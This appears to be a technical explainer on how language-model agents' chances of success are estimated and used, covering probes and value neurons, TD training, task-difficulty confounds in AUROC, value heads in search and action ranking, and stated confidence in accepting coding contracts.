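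A researcher can record activations at many points during a long solution and must choose what the probe should predict at each one. The simplest target is the final outcome, with recordings from successful attempts labeled 1 and those from failed attempts labeled 0. Temporal-difference (TD) training, a standard method in reinforcement learning, instead fits each estimate to the next one and uses the actual reward only as the target for the last estimate.

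Suppose a probe gives estimates of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6 at three points in an attempt, and the attempt then succeeds.

| Estimate | Error against the final outcome | TD error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 | 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3 |
| 0.7 | 1 − 0.7 = +0.3 | 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 |
| 0.6 | 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 | 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 |

The rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is a TD error of +0.3. During training, this error raises the estimate at the first point. Once the estimates are accurate, the same +0.3 means that the work between the two points raised the chance of success by 30 percentage points. The three TD errors add up to 0.6, the gap between the first estimate and the outcome, so each TD error shows how much of that gap arose at its step.

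Accurate estimates of success do not rise on average during an attempt. If an agent has a 0.4 chance of success and half of the possible continuations raise that chance to 0.7, the other half must lower it to an average of 0.1, because 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. If a model's estimates rise steadily in nearly every attempt, they therefore either start too low or end too high.

Xu and colleagues train their value probe this way. Their general formula for the error is

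δₜ = γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁)

where γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. They set it to 0.99999, which has almost no effect. They prefer TD training because a probe fitted to final outcomes can rely on fixed properties of the question, such as its topic, and ignore how the solution is going.

TD training doesn't remove that possibility, though. A perfect probe trained by either method would give the probability of success from the current situation, and before the model has written anything, the probe can base its estimate only on the question. Xu and colleagues compare their probe with the one from *No Answer Needed*, which is fitted to final outcomes, but the two probes differ in shape as well as in training target, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

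### Value neurons and "dopamine" neurons

Xu and colleagues' value probe is a small two-layer network that reads the activations of one of the model's layers and outputs one number. They use "neuron" for a single position in the list of activations. To find which neurons the probe depends on, they ranked them by the size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The probe's AUROC hardly changed, even with fewer than 1% of the neurons left. They call the remaining ones "value neurons".

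The pattern held for mathematics, science questions, coding and instruction-following, and for models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. The value neurons' positions were also fairly stable. Xu and colleagues compared the top 1% of neurons in Qwen-2.5-7B with the top 1% in a version further trained by reinforcement learning. Of the neurons in either set, 28% were in both, compared with about 0.5% for random sets. The value neurons thus seem to exist before this further training.

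This shows that a few neurons are enough to predict success about as well as the whole layer does. The other 99% of neurons may also contain information about success, since the same information can appear in many places at once.

Before the model starts its answer, the value neurons' predictions are only moderately accurate. Across four models and two benchmarks, their AUC ranged from 0.59 to 0.73.

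| Predictor, before the answer | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.67 |
| Question length | 0.62 |
| Probe from *No Answer Needed* | 0.60 |
| Stated confidence | 0.52 |
| Probability of the first token | 0.48 |

Question length, which can be measured without access to the model, was the second-best predictor. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, it did better than the value neurons on both benchmarks. Xu and colleagues also report results for the value neurons at whichever pruning level worked best, an advantage the other predictors did not have.

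When the probe was applied at the last token of a finished answer, its AUC was mostly above 0.8 for four models. This is clearly higher than the AUC before the answer, but the two results come from different sets of mathematics problems, so the difference doesn't show exactly how much the answer improved the probe's predictions.

Xu and colleagues trained a second probe to predict changes in value, using the TD errors between neighbouring paragraph breaks, where they had measured the value by restarting the model. A small set of neurons was again enough. They named these dopamine neurons, after the brain cells whose firing tracks whether a reward is better or worse than expected. In one example, a neuron's activation spikes when the model finds a key step in a problem it had seemed likely to fail. In another, the activation drops when the model makes a logical error.

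The average result is weaker than these examples. Among paragraphs that changed the value by more than 0.3, the rank correlation between predicted and measured TD errors in a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.28 across layers. With a cutoff of 0.1, it fell to 0.15.

Even so, the predictions were good enough to guide a search. A program had the model write four versions of each next paragraph and kept the one with the highest predicted TD error. Averaged over three models, accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the program picked at random. The estimate affects which paragraphs are kept only because software outside the model uses it to choose.

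Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had earlier reported TD learning inside Llama 3 70B. They studied how the model learns reinforcement-learning problems from examples in its prompt, not how it estimates its own chance of solving a problem.

### What removing value neurons does

To test whether a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model needs its value neurons to solve MATH500 problems, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero in one layer at a time, from layer 2 to layer 5. Accuracy fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, and was lowest for layer 5, at 1.2%. When they zeroed the same number of random neurons instead, accuracy was 74.6%.

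Their other controls also reduced accuracy much less. For example, they trained a probe of the same design to predict the next token instead of reward, and removing its top neurons left accuracy at 76.4%. Removing the neurons that a standard pruning method rates as most important lowered accuracy to 65.8%.

The effect also depended on the task. The next table shows accuracy with the value neurons of layer 2 set to zero.

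| Benchmark | Type of task | Original model | Value neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons may be specifically related to reward. Another possibility is that removing them adds a small error to every token the model writes. That would harm reasoning far more than factual recall, even if the neurons had nothing to do with reward. A solution to a MATH500 problem can run to thousands of tokens, and one early mistake can make the whole solution wrong, while the answer to a factual question is usually a name.

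The experiment also doesn't test whether the model uses an estimate of value to choose what to do. If it does, lowering the estimate should make the model more likely to abandon an approach or check its work, and raising the estimate should make it more likely to carry on. Setting neurons to zero isn't a controlled way to lower or raise the estimate, since zero need not correspond to a low estimate or to any estimate at all. The model gave fewer correct answers, but we would expect that from almost any serious damage to an early layer. Xu and colleagues suggest targeted steering of these neurons as a next step.

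Xu and colleagues warn that the value neurons may overlap with very large activations, which a network can depend on for reasons unrelated to reward, and that a probe trained on a different set of the model's answers might select different neurons. In layer 2, they tested removing several known kinds of unusually large or influential activations, which lowered the MATH500 score by at most 9.4 points. This weakens the worry about overlap in layer 2, but they did not run the same test in layer 5, where removing value neurons did the most harm. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication but do not describe its results.

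A third experiment found that removing 20% of the value neurons from earlier layers of a 14-billion-parameter model disrupted the activity of a dopamine neuron in layer 5, while removing random neurons had little effect. This shows that the dopamine neuron depends on the value neurons, but it does not show whether either kind of neuron affects the model's choices.

A model's activations can contain information that doesn't determine what the model writes. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one kind of probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first kind was right more often than the model, so the model sometimes answered incorrectly even though a probe could extract the correct answer.

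### Task difficulty as a confound

A success probe's high AUROC may come entirely from distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones, as with estimator B in the ten-task example. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two repairs to Django, a web framework. An agent attempted each repair ten times, succeeding nine times on the easy one and once on the hard one. A predictor could give every attempt at the easy repair a 0.9 chance of success and every attempt at the hard one 0.1 without using any information from the attempts.

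The ten successes and ten failures form 100 pairs of one success and one failure. In 81 pairs, the success is at the easy repair and the failure at the hard one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In one pair the repairs are reversed, so it ranks them incorrectly. In the remaining 18, both attempts are at the same repair and get the same score, so each pair counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 18 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.90, although the predictor does not distinguish successful attempts from failed ones at the same repair.

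Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the general relationship as

AUROC(pooled) = λ × AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(between)

Here λ is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same problem, "within" is the AUROC on those pairs, and "between" is the AUROC on all the others. In the Django example λ is 0.18. It shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows, and was about 0.0007 in a set of ten attempts at each of 500 software tasks. With only one attempt per question, as in *No Answer Needed*, λ is zero because no two attempts share a question.

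In 2025, Joey David reported that a probe could predict from the first four tokens of a long mathematical solution whether it would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.84. Bulut built a close copy of the probe using public data, which included 256 solutions to each problem by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and got 0.849. When he compared only solutions to the same problem, the probe scored 0.496, with a 95% interval from 0.466 to 0.527. It stayed at chance at all ten points he tested, up to 512 tokens into the solution.

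The pooled AUROC also fell as the model wrote more, to about 0.55 after 32 tokens. If the probe had been measuring progress toward a solution, its AUROC should have risen. Bulut's explanation is that the activations at the start still reflect the question, including its difficulty, and reflect it less as the model continues.

He then subtracted each problem's average activation and trained a new probe on what was left, to look for information that the original probe might have missed. The new probe's AUROC at 32 tokens was 0.556, slightly better than chance. The signal was much stronger on three of the 22 problems. On two of these, the failed solutions were far shorter than the successful ones, because the model had sometimes answered almost without reasoning. The early activations can therefore reveal some failures, but not the common ones on hard problems.

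Two controls can separate a task's difficulty from the progress of an attempt. One is to measure how well a predictor does with the question alone, and then how much the activations add. Bulut did this with two small models and found that early signals raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, but the test had only 17 problems, and the interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to +0.17. The other is to compare repeated attempts at the same task, which is more direct but requires many attempts. *Divergent Paths* (2026) builds this comparison into its predictor, which estimates an agent's chance of success by comparing its current attempt with a few finished attempts at the same task.

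### Probes on agents that use tools

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ran the same-task comparison on software agents. Two open-weight models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had each attempted 500 SWE-bench tasks ten times. The researchers fed the recorded text back through the models, read the activations after one, three, five and ten turns, and trained probes to predict whether the attempt would fail. They tested each probe on tasks left out of its training data.

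Within a task, the probes had a mean AUROC of 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. Only one of the Qwen probes was significantly better than chance, at 0.551. The Laguna test rules out an AUROC much above 0.55 but could not detect a smaller effect such as 0.53. It also excluded attempts that were too long to fit in memory.

Several checks suggest that the probes themselves worked. When the researchers added a feature that gave away the outcome, the AUROC was 1, and with random noise or shuffled labels it was close to 0.5. Probes could also recover from the activations which code repository the agent was working on and how much text it had produced so far, both of which can help predict failure across tasks. A predictor that used only the length of the attempt had a higher pooled AUROC than the best activation probe at every checkpoint, but its AUROC within tasks was 0.50.

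These results seem to conflict with those of Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Doomed from the Start*. They trained probes on three small models (1.7 to 7 billion parameters) that crafted items in the text game TextCraft or shopped on a simulated website. The probes predicted failure from the first round of interaction, when predictors based on the agent's visible behaviour were barely better than chance. Stopping attempts that looked likely to fail reduced the amount of generated text by up to 60%, with settings meant to let 90% of the attempts that would have succeeded continue.

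Ruan and colleagues also tested their probes on tasks that were not in the training data. A probe can't do well on these by memorizing which tasks the agent fails, but it can still learn features that hard tasks share, such as a long recipe in the crafting game, and detect them in new tasks. Much of the early signal could therefore reflect the difficulty of the task rather than anything about the particular attempt. Even then, giving up on tasks the agent can't do would reduce computation.

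The two studies' results may also differ because they tested different agents. Using predictors based on visible behaviour, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that failures were easier to predict within a task for weaker models. Across 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The AUROC also tended to rise later in an attempt. If a weaker model misreads a recipe, the mistake may be visible at once, while a stronger model may fail because of a detail it gets wrong near the end.

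Calling difficulty a confound can be misleading for estimates made before an attempt. If an agent solves a task one time in ten, the correct estimate before every attempt is 0.1, whether that attempt succeeds or fails. Even a perfect estimator would therefore have a within-task AUROC of 0.5 at the start. That result is evidence against the claim that a probe can detect an attempt going wrong, but not against the claim that the model represents its chance of solving the task.

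To support that second claim, a probe would have to detect what this particular model can do, not just what is hard for models in general. These are difficult to separate because models tend to fail at the same tasks. The success rates of Laguna and Qwen on the 500 software tasks had a correlation of 0.86, so a probe that had learned only general difficulty would predict both models' success well. The most informative tasks are those that one model solves and the other doesn't. On one such task, about token authentication, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B stated the same estimate, so their estimates didn't reflect the difference between them. Correct probe predictions for both models on tasks like this would be much stronger evidence of a self-estimate than a high AUROC over all tasks.

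## How value heads are trained and when they select actions

A value head and a probe can be the same small network, with the same activations as input and the same number as output. They differ in how developers use that number, and three uses are common.

| Arrangement | What goes in | What comes out | What uses the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic training | The current situation | V(s), the expected reward | The training procedure, to update the policy |
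| Tree search | A situation the search has reached | V(s) for that situation | The formula that decides which action to explore next |
| Ranking candidates | The current situation and a proposed action | Q(s, a), the expected reward after that action | Software that executes the highest-scoring action |

For each one, we can ask whether changing the number would change the agent's actions.

### Critics that train a policy

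Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) together with a value function (the critic). A well-known example is PPO, which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced. After each action, the training procedure calculates

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s is the situation before the action, s′ the situation after it, and r any reward that arrived in between. This is the TD error again, with the reward written separately. To judge an action, PPO adds up this error and the later ones in the attempt, as *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) sets out:

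A = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

The result estimates the action's advantage, or how much better it was than the policy's average action in that situation. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the later errors count. The successful attempt with estimates of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6 had TD errors of +0.3, −0.1 and +0.4. With no discount, the estimated advantage of its first action is 0.3 if λ is 0, 0.6 if λ is 1, and about 0.57 if λ is 0.95.

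Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. PPO limits the size of each update by clipping the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities. With a limit of 20%, for example, raising a probability of 0.10 beyond 0.12 in one update does not improve the training objective any further. PPO also trains the critic to minimize the squared difference between its estimates and the rewards that followed.

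λ determines how much a critic's errors affect the policy. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between action A, which leads to success 70% of the time, and action B, which does so 30% of the time. The critic correctly gives the starting situation 0.5, but swaps the values of the next two, giving 0.3 after A and 0.7 after B. If λ is 0, A's estimated advantage is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so training favours the worse action. If λ is 1 and there is no discount, the intermediate estimates cancel out and A's estimated advantage averages 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2, so training favours the better action.

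Once training ends, the policy can run without the critic. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) reports that most researchers and engineers deployed only the policy, and that others could not reuse the critics because the developers had not saved or released them. When the policy runs alone, the critic is a passive readout: changing its output does not affect the agent's actions, although the same change during training could have led to a different policy.

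A critic can also affect a policy through the network they share. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a common design with a shared encoder and two linear heads, one for the policy and one for the value. Training the value head changes the encoder, and therefore the features that the policy head receives. These features remain after developers remove the value head, so a probe might recover a good estimate of value from them even if the policy doesn't use that estimate.

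Some newer training methods have no critic. GRPO, for example, calculates advantages by comparing attempts within a group, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Choosing Before Acting*. An agent trained this way has no value head unless someone adds one.

*Don't throw away your value model!* proposes keeping PPO's critic and using it to guide a search while the language model generates text. The critic would help choose the output without changing its own weights.

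### Values inside a tree search

AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi, uses its value estimates every time it chooses a move. Its successor MuZero does the same but also learns its own model of how the game works, as *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) explains. Both use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible futures one simulation at a time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a simulation into four phases:

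1. **Selection:** starting from the current situation, the program follows the highest-scoring action at each point until it reaches a situation it hasn't explored.
2. **Expansion:** it adds this situation to the tree.
3. **Evaluation:** the value head estimates the new situation's value.
4. **Backup:** the program uses this estimate to update the average value of every action on the path that led there.

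The score in the selection phase is

score(a) = Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(s, a) is the average value the search has found after action a, P(s, a) is the probability the policy gives the action, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total for all actions. The second term is larger for actions to which the policy gives a high probability and which the search has rarely tried. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), c grows slowly with N but stays close to 1.25 for the first few hundred visits.

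Suppose the search has made 16 visits, so √N = 4.

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Average value, Q | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Policy's probability, P | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Visits | 12 | 4 |
| Exploration term | 1.25 × 0.7 × 4 / 13 ≈ 0.27 | 1.25 × 0.3 × 4 / 5 = 0.30 |
| Score | 0.77 | 0.90 |

The search explores B, although the policy gives A a higher probability. If the value head gives the new situation after B only 0.10, B's average falls to (4 × 0.60 + 0.10) / 5 = 0.50. B's score drops to 0.76, A's rises to 0.78, and the next simulation explores A. If the head had given 0.60 instead, B would have scored 0.86 and the search would have explored B again. A single estimate can therefore change which action the search explores next. The program bases its actual move on the visit counts. One wrong estimate among hundreds may not change that move, but a consistent change in the estimates can, so the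 value is decision-driving.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the original MuZero paper, compared play with search to taking the action the policy rated most probable. Search did better throughout training in Ms. Pac-Man, and longer searches improved play much more in Go than in Ms. Pac-Man. The comparison doesn't isolate the value head's contribution, because turning off search also removes lookahead. MuZero also trains its policy to imitate the search's choices, so even without search, the policy has learned from earlier value estimates.

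### Ranking a language model's candidate actions

A language-model agent can write almost anything as its next action, so no program can score every option. Instead, the model proposes a few actions and a value head ranks them. With rewards of 1 and 0 as before,

Q(s, a) = P(success | s, a)

is the probability of success if the agent takes action a and then continues as usual.

The model's own preferences may be a poor substitute for this ranking. Li, Zhang and colleagues looked at points where an agent could call different tools, and found that at 49% of them the model ranked a tool above an alternative with a higher success rate. If each point offered just two tools, the model's ranking was about as accurate as random guessing.

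Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *QLASS*, trained a value head to improve these choices. They began with Llama-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuned it on expert demonstrations, and let it explore each training task in many branching attempts. They then worked backwards from the final rewards, giving each action the value

Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

with γ = 0.9 and the maximum taken over the next actions that the agent had tried. A second copy of the language model, with a small value head on top, learned to predict these values. In use, the agent proposes two actions at each step, and the software executes the one with the higher predicted value.

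The next table shows the average reward, multiplied by 100, on simulated shopping (WebShop), science experiments (SciWorld) and household chores (ALFWorld). The last two columns cover tasks the agent had not seen in training.

| Method | WebShop | SciWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned agent | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| The same agent trained further with PPO | 64.2 | 51.7 | 29.1 |
| Best of six whole attempts | 67.9 | 57.6 | 69.4 |
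| QLASS | 70.3 | 66.4 | 82.8 |

QLASS beats the best-of-six baseline, even though that baseline picks the attempt with the highest true reward, which an agent would not normally know. PPO made the agent much worse on ALFWorld, so that run is a poor guide to what training with a critic can achieve.

In one ALFWorld task, the fine-tuned agent cooled a lettuce and put it on the counter as instructed, but then kept opening and closing the fridge until it ran out of steps. The value head scored closing the fridge at only 0.10, and QLASS stopped once the task was done.

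QLASS's advantage may not come entirely from the value head, because its published algorithm can also run several guided attempts and keep the one with the highest true reward. The paper gives the number of attempts only for a separate self-training experiment, which used one, so it is unclear whether this selection raised the scores in the table.

QLASS rescales the values in each task's tree, making the lowest 0 and the highest 1, so they aren't probabilities of success either. For example, values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 become 0, 0.25 and 1. The order stays the same, which is enough to choose between two actions, but an output of 0 could now mean a 50% chance of success. The training targets are also optimistic because they take the maximum over the continuations tried after an action. An action therefore counts as good if any of those continuations went well, even if the agent usually fails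 from there.

In the intervention test, swapping the scores of two different candidates makes the software execute the other one. The scores only determine which of the proposed actions is selected, so they have no effect when the candidates are identical. On WebShop, the agent's proposals were often so similar that Lin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the task to get more variety.

Li, Zhang and colleagues trained their scoring network on pairs of tool calls available in the same context. The network learns to predict each call's value and the difference between the two values, which matters more for choosing between the calls. On one benchmark, this fuller training reduced the average error in the predicted difference from 0.48 to 0.21. A second head estimates how reliable the value is, and the software multiplies the two outputs, so it doesn't always select the call with the highest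 estimated chance of success. For example, a call with a value of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.5 scores 0.40, which is lower than the 0.54 scored by a call with a value of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.9.

Averaged over three benchmarks and two models, the full agent succeeded on 49.7% of tasks, compared with 45.7% without the reliability head and 43.7% when the value network did not choose actions during training. These comparisons mix the network's effect on action selection with its effect on policy training, because the network also supplied the policy's training rewards and its choices affected the data the policy learned from. GPT-4o, rather than an automatic test, judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

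### The same network as a probe and as a planner

*V-VLAPS* (Ren, Salamatian and colleagues, 2026) uses a failure probe as part of a planner for Octo, a model that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. An earlier system, SAFE, used a small network trained on the activations of such models to warn when a robot was likely to fail. Ren and colleagues built a similar network for Octo, with about 2.4 million parameters, and left Octo unchanged. They added its output to the score that a tree search uses to pick movements.

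This is the clearest example of how small the difference between a probe and a value head can be. The network's output does not affect the robot's next movement when it only raises an alarm, but it can change that movement once the search includes it in its score. Neither use requires retraining the network or Octo.

SAFE's network predicts success or failure, while Ren and colleagues train theirs to predict a discounted outcome, which is 0.99ᵏ if the attempt succeeds k decisions later and 0 if it fails. A certain success 100 decisions away therefore has a value of 0.37.

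They compared Octo alone, Octo with a search that has no value term, and Octo with the value-guided search, on simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The searches had either 600 or 1,800 seconds per attempt. The table shows success rates, and each figure in the first two rows is based on 100 attempts.

| Tasks | Octo alone | Search, 600 s | Search with value, 600 s | Search, 1,800 s | Search with value, 1,800 s |
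|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 37% | 82% | 85% | 87% | 93% |
| LIBERO-10 (long tasks) | 38% | 77% | 75% | 81% | 85% |
| Average of all five sets | 60.2% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 88.4% | 91.6% |

Most of the improvement over Octo alone came from searching. The two searches differ only in the value term, so comparing them shows the effect of removing it. With 600 seconds, removing it made no difference to the average success rate. With 1,800 seconds, the value-guided search was 3.2 points ahead. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since the difference is about 1.7 standard errors if we treat the 500 attempts per method as independent. On one hard task, the search succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts with the value term and 13 of 20 without it.

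In 13 of the 15 failures on three difficult LIBERO-Object tasks, the shorter search ran out of time before choosing its first movement. In those cases, the value head's estimates for the candidate movements all lay between −0.01 and 0.02. Differences this small can hardly affect the search, even though its scoring formula includes the estimates. If the search has tried two candidates once each, a policy probability of 0.3 instead of 0.2 adds 0.05 to a candidate's score, which is more than the 0.03 range of the value estimates.

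Ren and colleagues attribute the low values to the distance to the goal. But discounting alone wouldn't push them this low, since a success 100 decisions away would still have a value of 0.37. The head seems mostly to have predicted failure, which would be reasonable if Octo usually fails from these positions on its own.

The experiment also does not show whether the longer search improved because the values were accurate. Adding any new term to the score changes which branches the search explores, and that change alone could explain the improvement. A control with a randomly initialized value head, or one trained on shuffled outcomes, would distinguish the two explanations. Ren and colleagues suggested both controls but did not run them.

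### Showing the value to the agent

Developers can show the agent a value and let it decide what to do, instead of having software choose the action. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025) did this with a GPT-4 agent in *Planning without Search*. Before each action, the agent writes a short plan. A language model then describes four possible outcomes, two good and two bad, and a small value network estimates how likely each one is to follow. The agent reads the outcomes with their probabilities and may revise its plan once.

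In one test, the agent had to persuade a simulated donor to give to a charity. It first planned to describe the charity's achievements. The value network estimated a 0.11 probability that the donor would become interested and a 0.58 probability that they would remain unconvinced. The agent changed its plan and offered evidence of how the charity accounts for its money.

The value network's inputs are embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of the plan, the outcome and a summary of the interaction so far. Hong and colleagues trained the network on recorded attempts by weaker agents, so they didn't need access to GPT-4's activations or weights.

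They compared the full method with the same kind of agent without a value network, and with two reduced versions. The first shows the agent a single number for the chance of success. The second drops the revision step and has the agent choose among five of its own plans.

| Method | WebShop score | WebShop success | Wins at Avalon | Average donation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No value network | 55.1 | 27% | 21% | $0.54 |
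| Single success estimate | 55.4 | 27% | 25% | $0.53 |
| Choice among five plans | 55.6 | 30% | 28% | $0.61 |
| Full method | 78.2 | 48% | 47% | $0.87 |

(Avalon is a game of hidden roles in which players try to work out who is on which side.)

The full method did about as well on WebShop as the best search-based competitor, which scored 77.1 with a different underlying model. It took 5 seconds per decision, compared with 46 for the competitor. The single success estimate gave almost no improvement. Hong and colleagues conclude that the agent does not use the estimate effectively. The estimate might also have been inaccurate, and they don't report its accuracy separately.

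No software makes the agent act on this value, so whether it affects decisions depends on the agent. The intervention test would involve changing the probabilities in the text and checking whether the agent revised its plan differently. The results suggest that the critic's feedback as a whole matters, but they can't separate the effect of the probabilities from that of the imagined outcomes. For example, reading that a donor may remain unconvinced could help the agent improve its plan even if the stated probability is wrong.

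### Selecting actions without a numerical value

Selection can also improve an agent without any numerical estimate of success. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one model propose four or eight actions at every turn. A second model read the task, the history and the proposals, and returned the list position of the one it judged best. The agent ran only that action. They tested two proposing models on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with four attempts per task.

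| Proposing model | No selection | Best of 4 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |

(The figures with selection are averages over two selecting models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.)

The agents also needed 38% to 51% fewer turns, partly because the selectors avoided repeating failed commands and preferred actions that edited or tested something over ones that only explored. But writing and comparing all the candidates took 3.6 to 8.7 times as many output tokens. Both selectors are stronger than either proposing model, and Bhandari and colleagues did not test a weaker selector, so some of the gain may come from having a better model check the candidates.

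They also give a condition for when selection helps. The chosen actions must have an average advantage of at least zero, measured against the original policy in the situations the guided agent reaches. Small gains can accumulate. If each turn's choice raises the chance of success by an average of 0.2 percentage points, 40 turns raise it by 8 points. The condition depends only on how good the selected actions are, so a selector can meet it with badly calibrated estimates or none at all.

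### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Choosing the action with the highest value makes overestimation more likely. Suppose five candidates all have a true success probability of 0.5, and the value head's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the estimates are right. But the highest of five such errors averages 1.16 standard deviations above zero, so the selected action's estimate averages

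0.5 + 1.16 × 0.1 ≈ 0.62

although its true chance is still 0.5. With two candidates the average would be 0.56, and with eight it would be 0.64. Generating more candidates therefore makes the selected estimate less accurate, even if the value head stays the same.

Selection can still improve the agent's choices. Suppose two candidates have true success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, with the same errors as before. The software picks the better one about 76% of the time, so the chosen action's true probability averages 0.576, compared with 0.55 for a random pick. The estimate for the chosen action averages 0.62, which is about 4 percentage points too high.

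The software can choose worse actions when the head's errors are larger for some actions than for others. Suppose the head always correctly estimates 0.6 for a familiar action, while its estimates for an unfamiliar action are normally distributed around the true value of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The software will choose the unfamiliar action about 31% of the time, always because the head has overestimated its value. Multiplying each value estimate by an estimate of its reliability, as Li, Zhang and colleagues do, could reduce this problem if the reliability estimates are good.

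Overestimating every candidate action by the same amount doesn't change which one is chosen, so what the head needs is to rank actions in the same situation well. A high AUROC across many tasks doesn't guarantee this, since it may reflect only differences in difficulty between tasks. Bhandari and colleagues cite evidence that a judge can score well overall without reliably ranking options within the same situation.

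A value head can also become inaccurate by improving the agent's success rate. Ren and colleagues trained theirs on attempts by Octo alone, which succeeded 60% of the time in their tests. The longer value-guided search succeeded 92% of the time. Even a perfect estimate of Octo's own chances would therefore be far too low for the combined system. Retraining the head on guided attempts would correct this, which Ren and colleagues propose as a next step.

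### Comparing all three estimates on one agent

No published study appears to measure stated, probed and value-head estimates on the same agent. The nearest comparisons cover two of the three, and most use questions instead of agent tasks.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared linear probes with stated confidence on the same open-weight models. The probes did better in all three subject areas. For factual recall and logical reasoning, they nearly halved the calibration error and raised the AUROC by 0.09 to 0.15. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that compared stated confidence, answer probabilities and probes on a shared set of questions. Neither comparison included a value head.

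Mammen and colleagues compared probes for agents with confidence signals from outside the model's activations. One probe averages the activations at every action except the final submission, reduces them to 64 numbers and uses these to predict success. Because it needs activations from the whole attempt, it can't help choose actions while the agent is working.

Not all agents in value-head studies allow a full comparison of stated estimates, probes and value heads. Octo outputs movements, so it can't state its chance of success. The QLASS agent writes text, so it would be a better candidate. A researcher could ask it how likely each proposed action is to lead to success, train a probe on its unchanged activations, and compare both estimates with the value head's ranking of the same actions. Using each estimate in turn to choose the actions would then show whether the most accurate one also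 leads to the most successes.

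## Whether stated estimates predict which tasks an agent accepts

Software usually doesn't act on a language model's stated chance of success, and the model's own choices may or may not match it. A simple check is to offer the model tasks it can decline and see whether it accepts the ones to which it gives high estimates.

Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, each for a short Python problem. A contract paid $1 for a success and cost $1 for a failure. For each one, the model estimated its likelihood of success and decided whether to accept. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was told whether the code had passed and how much it had earned so far. If it declined, it did not find out whether it would have succeeded. Earlier contracts stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them.

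Half of the contracts were within the models' abilities. The researchers collected 271 problems that every tested model had solved and 193 that every one had failed. They then used all 512 (2⁹) possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable problems across nine contracts, filling each pattern with randomly chosen problems. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, received slightly adjusted sets. With this even split, accepting everything or declining everything earns nothing on average, while perfect foresight earns $0.50 per contract. The selection leaves out the borderline tasks found in real work, so the choices here were probably easier than most.

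### The expected-utility rule

Economists judge whether choices make sense given an agent's beliefs by asking whether they maximize expected utility. Let u(w) be the value the agent places on a profit of w dollars. With no profit or loss so far, it should accept a contract when

p × u(+1) + (1 − p) × u(−1) > u(0)

where p is its estimate of success. If every dollar matters equally, then u(w) = w and the rule reduces to the familiar threshold of 0.5.

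Suppose such an agent states 0.75 for every contract but succeeds on only half. It expects to earn 0.75 − 0.25 = $0.50 per contract, or $4.50 over nine, so it accepts them all. On average it earns 0.5 − 0.5 = $0. Each decision follows correctly from the stated estimate, but the results are poor because the estimate is wrong. Barkan and colleagues similarly conclude that their models made approximately rational decisions based on estimates that were too high.

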